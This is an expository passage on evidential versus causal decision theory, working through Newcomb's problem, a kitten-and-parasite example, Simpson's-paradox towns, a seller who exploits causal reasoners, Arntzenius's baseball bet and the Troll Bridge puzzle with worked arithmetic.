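Once a kitten appears, both kinds of EDT agent leave it alone, because petting is bad news. Only 20 of the 420 people who don't pet the kitten are infected, so the value at that point is −10 × 20/420, or −0.48. The action-evidential agent first works out its chance of meeting a kitten from all 1,000 people, since skipping the doctor tells it nothing about the parasite:

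0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.29

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent also conditions on not petting the kitten later, which removes the 180 people who do. In this model, people who meet no kitten still make a second choice that has no effect, and half of them happen to choose what the plan prescribes. So the agent also removes 200 of the 400 people in the first column. That leaves 620 people, 220 of them infected:

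220/620 × (−10) ≈ −3.55

This is better than −4, so the agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence of its own good health.

The calculation doesn't quite match that explanation, because the result depends on the choice that has no effect. If everybody without a kitten made the prescribed choice, all 400 would remain in the count. The agent would then count 420 infected people out of 820, giving a value of −5.12, and it would see the doctor. Infected people seldom meet a kitten, so they seldom have a chance to break the plan, which makes keeping to it a sign of infection.

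According to the explanation in words, the agent should condition on what it *would* do if a kitten appeared, whether or not one does. If the same percentages apply to people who never meet a kitten, 100 of the 500 infected people and 400 of the 500 healthy people would leave one alone, so an agent who would do the same has a 0.2 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, which is much better than going, so the agent skips the doctor. "Conditioning on the policy" can therefore mean learning that one's acts will match a plan or learning that one has a certain disposition, and in this example the two meanings can lead to opposite choices.

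Everitt and colleagues allow a policy-evidential agent only plans that it would still endorse later. This usually rules out planning to do something out of character if an unwelcome event happens, which might seem to make the event less likely. For example, conditioning on a plan to behave very oddly if it rains could make rain improbable, but if it did rain, the odd act would usually not be the best one.

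### Why replacing the later acts changes nothing

A CDT agent also sees the doctor. Its chance of infection stays at 0.5 whatever it plans, so skipping the doctor and petting any kitten that appears is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−9)) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.4. It would get the same figure if it replaced all its acts at once instead of one at a time. Everitt and colleagues prove in Proposition 7 that replacing the whole plan always gives the next observation the same probability as replacing only the next act.

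The proof follows from the factors. For two steps, with later act *a*₂ and later observation *e*₂, replacing both acts gives:

P(e, e₂|h, do(a, a₂)) = Σ P(s|h) × P(e|s, h, a) × P(e₂|s, h, a, e, a₂)

To find the probability of *e* alone, the agent adds up over every possible *e*₂. Those probabilities sum to one, so the last factor disappears and takes *a*₂ with it:

P(e|h, do(a, a₂)) = Σ P(s|h) × P(e|s, h, a)

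This is the formula for replacing the next act alone. Longer plans work the same way, one step at a time from the end.

Conditioning keeps a further factor, P(a₂|s, h, a, e), the probability of the later act given the hidden state. In the kitten problem, the probability of not petting is 0.2 for infected people and 0.8 for healthy ones. Because this probability varies with the state, the later act is evidence about the parasite and so about whether a kitten will appear. The factor can also vary with *e*, and Everitt and colleagues note that the policy-evidential value may therefore differ from the other two even when the agent already knows the hidden state.

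Proposition 7 is consistent with the earlier result that replacing D makes one-boxing worth $990,000, because the two involve different replacements. The "policy" in the proposition is a list of future acts, and replacing them cuts every arrow from the hidden state to those acts. This doesn't change a forecast the predictor has already made, so a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem still compares $500,000 with $501,000 however many steps it plans. D is the rule the agent had when the predictor examined it, so replacing D changes the forecast as well as the acts.

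## Arguments over which calculation should guide choice

Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should choose by V or by U. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2 percent favoured one. One-boxing was more popular in an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, where 65 percent of the 40 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and claimed that 92 percent of one-boxers had found the prize, against 17 percent of two-boxers. Neal points out that no such program existed, the stakes were about a dollar and the participants spent little time deliberating. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose after careful thought.

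### Dominance and the friend behind the boxes

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one. The friend is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows the friend would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one holds a million dollars or nothing. An agent that takes one box is ignoring the advice of someone who knows more and wants the agent to do well.

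A defender of EDT can agree with the friend, because taking both boxes also has the higher V for anyone who can see the contents. The two sides disagree about whether advice that holds for each possible fact also holds for someone who doesn't know which fact is true. That inference failed for the student deciding whether to study. According to CDT, it is safe whenever the act doesn't cause the state, while according to EDT, it is safe only when the act carries no information about the state. The friend's advice illustrates the causal condition but gives no independent reason to prefer it.

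The philosopher John Pollock tried to supply an argument for taking both boxes. In his version of the problem, a gene inclines people towards one choice or the other, and the predictor fills the box according to the gene. For $500, the agent can take a test that reveals which variant it has. Whatever the result, the agent would then know what was in the box and would take both. Pollock concludes that the agent should take both now and save the $500.

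Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the agent faces a different problem after the test, because its act is no longer a sign of what the box contains. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference has already assumed that EDT is false. Ahmed's reply shows that EDT is consistent, but its followers are still in the uncomfortable position of having to take one box while knowing that either test result would make them take both.

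### Why one-boxers are richer

At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. One-boxers often ask their opponents, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards irrational choices, irrational people will get rich, and Lewis answered in much the same way. On this view, the two-boxers who found an empty box never had a chance at the million.

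Calling one-boxing irrational, as the reply does, assumes the point in dispute. But whichever choice is rational, one-boxers and two-boxers mostly faced different boxes, and among people who faced the same kind of box, the two-boxers got $1,000 more.

Neal makes this point clearer with an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population, based on what most of them would do. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. Two towns of 1,000 people, one with each share, illustrate the possible outcomes.

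| | One-boxers | Their winnings | Two-boxers | Their winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town where most take one box | 800 | $1,000,000 each | 200 | $1,001,000 each |
| Town where most take both | 200 | $0 each | 800 | $1,000 each |
| Both towns together | 1,000 | $800,000 on average | 1,000 | $201,000 on average |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer than their neighbours in each town, yet one-boxers are $599,000 richer when the towns are combined, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*. If a participant conditions, thinks both kinds of town equally likely and considers herself typical, she should use the figures in the bottom row, so V is higher for taking one box. But taking one box can't move her to the richer town. One group can therefore be richer on average even though every member would have gained by choosing differently.

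Her choice is good evidence only while she knows little about the group. Neal calculates how quickly this evidence weakens in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers from the same population, with payoffs like those in the dilemma with a twin. Suppose one of them has as much information as if she had seen *n* such people choose, half of them cooperating. If she cooperates, her probability that the other will cooperate rises from 0.5 by 1/(2n + 2). V is higher for cooperating only if this increase is more than 0.0005, which requires *n* to be below about 1,000. With more data, V and U are both higher for defecting.

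A predictor who studies individuals must likewise know something that those individuals don't. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor who works out the probability that the player will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the predictor has no more information than the player, the player learns nothing about that probability from choosing, so V favours taking both boxes, but if the predictor is nearly omniscient, V favours taking one.

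When the stakes are $1,000 and $1,000,000, the predictor needs only slightly more knowledge than the player for V to favour one box. Suppose the player thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, and expects the predictor's extra data to raise or lower that probability by *d*, with equal chances. The probability of a full box is then 0.5 + 2*d*² if she takes one box and 0.5 − 2*d*² if she takes both. V favours one box when 4*d*² is more than 0.001, so a shift from 0.5 to 0.516 or 0.484 is enough.

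### Scoring theories by what a population would earn

Comparing the winnings of actual one-boxers and two-boxers does not show what would happen if people reasoned differently. Sjölander therefore takes the perspective of a policymaker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and scores each theory by the average payoff that would result.

Write *x* for the small prize and *z* for the large one. In Newcomb's problem, the score is:

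x × P(takes both boxes) + z × P(predicted to take one box)

If everybody follows CDT, everybody takes both boxes and gets *x* for certain. If everybody follows EDT, nobody gets *x*, but the predictor may forecast one-boxing more often. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing forecast under CDT minus its probability under EDT. Then:

Score of CDT − score of EDT = x − z × Δ

CDT scores higher when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes, and EDT scores higher when Δ is above it.

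| Effect of the theory on the forecast, Δ | Theory with the higher score | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.1 | EDT | $99,000 |
| 0.98 | EDT | $979,000 |

The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine Δ. If it reads people's reasoning and remains 99 percent accurate whichever theory they follow, Δ is 0.98. If it relies on age and sex, it might be just as accurate about people now, but teaching them another theory wouldn't change its forecasts. Δ would then be zero, and following CDT would yield $1,000 more.

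The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent has correct beliefs about the averages that its theory uses.
- The predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box.
- Two theories that give everybody the same advice lead to the same forecasts.

The first assumption is strange for EDT because the averages come from the actual population, where people make different choices. If everyone followed EDT, there would be no two-boxers whose winnings an agent could compare with its own.

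Sjölander also proves that CDT never scores below EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor responds to the theory. Under a third theory, *personal decision theory*, each agent maximises its own payoff instead of the population's average. If smoking were better for 60 people in 100 and worse for the other 40, CDT in his formulation would recommend smoking to everybody, while personal decision theory would recommend the better option for each person. In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and scores the same as CDT.

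This measure is itself a form of replacement, since it swaps the decision procedure before the predictor makes its forecast. It gives a sensible answer to the policymaker's question, but a person standing in front of the boxes faces a different question because the forecast already exists. A causal decision theorist can accept that schools should teach EDT if Δ is large and still maintain that taking both boxes is the right choice once they are closed.

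### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Critics have often seen Newcomb's problem as science fiction, which gives both sides an excuse to distrust intuitions about it. Neal replies by describing a predictor that someone with enough money and little concern for ethics could build with present technology. The predictor sorts people by facts such as their birthplace, height and brain volume, and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then estimates what share of each category would take one box.

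People may not do what they say they would do, so the predictor gets its estimates by watching people play staged games. It gives the players false evidence of its accuracy. If it predicts their choices less accurately than it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new group, and it repeats this until the claim is true.

Suppose people fall into two categories. The larger contains 80 percent of people, 5 percent of whom take one box, and the smaller contains the other 20 percent, 55 percent of whom take one box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. It can equalise these figures by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9 percent of the larger one, which makes it right about 77.0 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

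In an example with three categories, the highest accuracy a predictor can achieve for one-boxers and two-boxers alike is 70.7 percent. It reaches 94.12 percent when all the one-boxers belong to a category that contains a tenth of the population, even though most people in that category take both boxes. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to their participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. They chose the rule after seeing those answers, so it would probably do worse with new people. But V favours one box as long as accuracy is above just 50.05 percent.

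V also depends on what the participant knows. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and V favours taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, she can rely on the predictor's general accuracy. Neal works out a case in between, in which the general accuracy is 0.7 and there are two categories. The participant knows her own category and the size of each, but nothing about how people in either tend to choose. She should put the accuracy in her own case at 0.717 if her category contains 80 percent of people and at 0.631 if it contains 20 percent. V favours taking one box in both cases.

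Neal argues that she should take both boxes anyway. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, family ties and the books they have read. Any of these differences might explain why a participant's choice tends to match the forecast. He thinks that if she knew the true explanation, she would see that taking both was better, just as smoking is better for someone who knows about the lesion. Since this holds for every possible explanation, she doesn't need to know which is true.

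This is the dominance argument with causal explanations in place of box contents, so Ahmed's reply still applies. The scenario adds an ordinary mechanism, so anyone who takes one box here can't defend the choice by saying that the predictor might have mysterious powers.

Neal connects the smoking lesion with Newcomb's problem by describing a lesion that affects how people decide instead of what they want. In his version, everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but people with the lesion tend to follow CDT. They have no special craving to notice, so the tickle defence doesn't apply. Neal would still smoke, because deliberately reasoning badly doesn't remove a lesion. He concedes that a follower of EDT might abstain.

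He also thinks that EDT would recommend paying for a test for this lesion and then smoking whatever the result. The numbers from the kitten example give a different result. Leaving the kitten alone has a V of −2. If asking for the test is no evidence about the parasite, taking a free test and then petting the kitten whatever the result has a V of −4. An EDT agent would therefore refuse the test, much as it refuses to look into the opaque box. This choice is still odd, but because the agent avoids free information, not because it pays for information it won't use.

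The category predictor also shows how much the individual's question can differ from the policymaker's. One participant who changes her mind does not affect data the predictor has already collected. If everybody followed EDT and the predictor then collected new data, it would forecast one-boxing for the whole population. Δ would be 1, and EDT would score $999,000 more than CDT. Even then, a single person who took both boxes would get an extra $1,000.

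### Near-perfect prediction by simulation

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor almost never makes a mistake. Neal argues that to be right about 9,999 people in 10,000, a predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail. General facts about people wouldn't be enough, because some people's choices depend on small events, such as whether they recall a particular memory or their pencil breaks during a calculation.

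He assumes *functionalism*, the view that anything that works in the same way as a thinking person is also conscious. The simulated participant would then have the same kind of experience as the real one, and neither could tell which they were. Suppose the participant thinks they are equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real participant to get the money.

- If the participant is real, taking one box loses $1,000.
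- If the participant is simulated, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box.

The advantage of one-boxing by replacement is therefore:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

Here the act may cause the state, so taking both boxes no longer dominates. V is also higher for taking one box, by 999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. This advantage is nearly twice as large under V because V also counts the other participant's choice, which will probably be the same.

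A predictor whose simulations vary might run three and follow the majority. If every version of the participant uses an unpredictable random method, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The real participant then occasionally gets the extra $1,000 while the simulated majority still takes one box. On average, this plan earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

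If Neal is right, a person can't use the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor as an argument against CDT, because CDT agrees. But the argument relies on contestable premises. A participant who would care nothing for the real participant's winnings if simulated gets the usual advice from CDT, which is to take both. If simulations have no experiences, a conscious participant knows that they are real, and Neal himself would then treat the case like prediction by categories. Nobody knows whether a detailed enough simulation of a person is possible, and he doubts that it is. (A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, but he regards its choice as a separate problem.)

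### A seller who profits from causal decision theorists

Critics of CDT have also looked for bets that its followers accept and lose. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice, with 75% accuracy, and has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer has no means of randomizing that the seller can't predict.

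The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes. The probabilities that she predicted the first and that she predicted the second therefore add up to at most one, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less. That box contains $3 with a probability of at least 0.5. By replacement, buying it is worth at least:

0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50

Buying nothing is worth $0, so a CDT agent buys a box. But the seller foresees a purchase three times in four and leaves that box empty. The average result of buying is:

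0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent uses this figure for either box and walks away.

The seller could also offer, the day before, to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept the $0.20 by refusing the offer and then not buying a box, but it knows that it would buy one.

A defender of CDT can blame the buyer's losses on the rule against unpredictable choices. If the buyer could toss a coin that the seller couldn't foresee, the chosen box would contain $3 at least half the time, and the buyer would gain $0.50 or more on average. The defender can also argue that a friend who could see into the boxes would never advise walking away, because at least one box always contains $3. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows what such a friend would recommend. Here the buyer doesn't know which box the friend would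 name and tends to pick the wrong one, so it doesn't help to know that one of the purchases would be profitable.

An unfriendly predictor can cause trouble for conditioning too. Hoang imagines an agent with separate parts for forming beliefs and making decisions, where the first part is never certain what the second will do. The agent must choose one of *n* boxes, and a predictor who knows its beliefs puts a dollar in the first box that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. The agent can work out which box that is, but it still assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing a box that conditioning values less. So failure in one hostile problem doesn't refute a theory. The seller's game is stronger evidence against CDT because CDT recommends buying even though the buyer could avoid the loss by doing nothing.

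### Buying and selling the same ticket

According to another betting argument, an agent should expect the same value from an act whether it calculates by conditioning or by counterfactual replacement, because otherwise a bookmaker could buy bets at one price and sell them at the other.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is at first equally likely to make either choice. A bookmaker offers it $0.03 for a ticket that will pay the bookmaker $1 if the opaque box is full. Taking one box cancels the deal, so the ticket matters only if the agent takes both boxes, in which case the chance of a full box is 0.01. Selling looks profitable, even to a CDT agent, because its later choice is still an ordinary uncertain event.

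At the time of choice, the bookmaker adds the option of taking both boxes and buying the ticket back for $0.40. An agent that replaces the act uses P(full) = 0.5, so it values the ticket at $0.50 and accepts. It has then lost $0.37 whatever is in the box. An agent that conditions values the ticket at $0.01 throughout and never buys it back.

The loss depends on the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. As the agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, P(full) falls. Once that confidence passes 0.602, the ticket looks worth less than $0.40 and the agent refuses it. A CDT agent that knows it follows CDT is sure from the start that it will take both boxes, so it values the ticket at about $0.01 each time. The agent can't avoid the loss this way in the seller's game, because growing more confident that it will buy one box makes the other look better, as with Tereza's two cities.

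The two calculations also differ in whether experience can test them. Suppose an agent plays many rounds against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. It gets $10 whenever it takes only the opaque box and $1 whenever it takes both. Someone who believes in replacement can still say after each $10 that taking both would have paid $11, and after each $1 that taking only the opaque box would have paid nothing. No result contradicts this, since nobody sees what the other choice would have paid. Expectations formed by conditioning concern only the act the agent performs, so each round tests them. This is an advantage for conditioning, but it doesn't show that claims about the other choice are false.

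### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius devised a bet that EDT agents lose. The Yankees win 90 percent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, an agent has to choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

A bet on the Yankees earns $0.70 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox loses $0.70. But before the agent chooses, an infallible predictor of both the bet and the game announces whether the agent will win.

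If an EDT agent is told it will win its bet, it compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. If it is told it will lose, it compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. Either way it bets on the Red Sox, so it loses an average of $0.70 a game. A CDT agent that initially thinks it is equally likely to make either bet still gives the Yankees a 0.9 chance of winning after either announcement, so it bets on them and earns an average of $0.70 a game.

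A thousand bettors on each side show how an EDT agent could defend itself.

| | Told "win" | Told "lose" | Average for all bettors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 900 people, $1 each | 100 people, −$2 each | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | 100 people, $2 each | 900 people, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

Among people who heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox did better, but overall they did worse. This is the same kind of reversal as in the two towns. Each theory applies one rule to both cases. EDT compares people who have the same information. Participants in the towns don't know which town they are in, so EDT combines the towns, but bettors have heard the announcement, so EDT separates them by what they heard. CDT compares people who face the same facts beyond their control. It separates the towns, because nobody's choice can change which town they are in, and combines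 the announcements, because what a bettor hears depends partly on the bet. We can't use average winnings to decide which comparison is right, because the two theories disagree about whose winnings to average.

The loss also depends on when the agent evaluates its options. If it used V to choose a policy before the announcement, it would bet on the Yankees every time. It loses because it updates on the announcement and then also conditions on its act, as an agent in XOR blackmail does after receiving the letter.

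The CDT agent's success isn't guaranteed either. If it is already 90 percent sure that it will bet on the Yankees, hearing "lose" is evidence that the Red Sox will win, and the chance of a Yankees win falls to 0.5. U is then −$0.50 for betting on the Yankees and $0.50 for betting on the Red Sox. The agent leans towards the Red Sox, which makes the Yankees look better again. This set-up therefore causes trouble for both formulas, though an agent that always follows EDT's advice loses more.

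### Troll Bridge

The ticket argument suggests that expectations by replacement should match those by conditioning, but the *Troll Bridge* puzzle shows why it may be unwise to define one as the other. An agent reaches a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when the troll blows it up is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross. A consistent agent could cross and get 10.

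Now suppose the agent chooses by conditioning and can prove things about its own reasoning. It argues as follows:

1. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Conditioning on crossing would then give −10, so I would stay put if my reasoning were consistent. If I crossed anyway, my reasoning would have to be inconsistent.
3. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to an explosion.

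The agent has shown that if it can prove the claim "crossing leads to an explosion", then the claim is true. By *Löb's theorem*, a sufficiently strong formal system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it does not cross, no matter how unlikely it thought it was that its reasoning was inconsistent.

An agent that replaces the act can avoid this. The value it assigns to crossing doesn't have to follow from what it can prove about crossing, so it might still expect 10 and cross even if it had the proof. Step 2 then fails, and the agent never gets the proof. It crosses safely and receives 10, which is also what it would expect by conditioning. The two expectations are equal in the actual case and differ only when we suppose that the proof exists.

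One proposed solution builds on this difference. The agent would learn its expectations by replacement and bring them into line with its conditional expectations as it gained experience, without calculating one from the other. It would then avoid the losses on the ticket and still be able to cross the bridge. When the proposal appeared, nobody had worked out the details, including which rules would make the two kinds of expectation converge without also forcing the agent to accept step 2.

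The puzzle affects only agents that trust their own proofs completely and use them when they condition. A program that learned only by trial and error would never construct the argument. If the troll instead blew up the bridge whenever somebody crossed because replacement and conditioning gave different values, staying put would be correct. In the original puzzle, the agent could cross safely and stays put only because of how it conditions.
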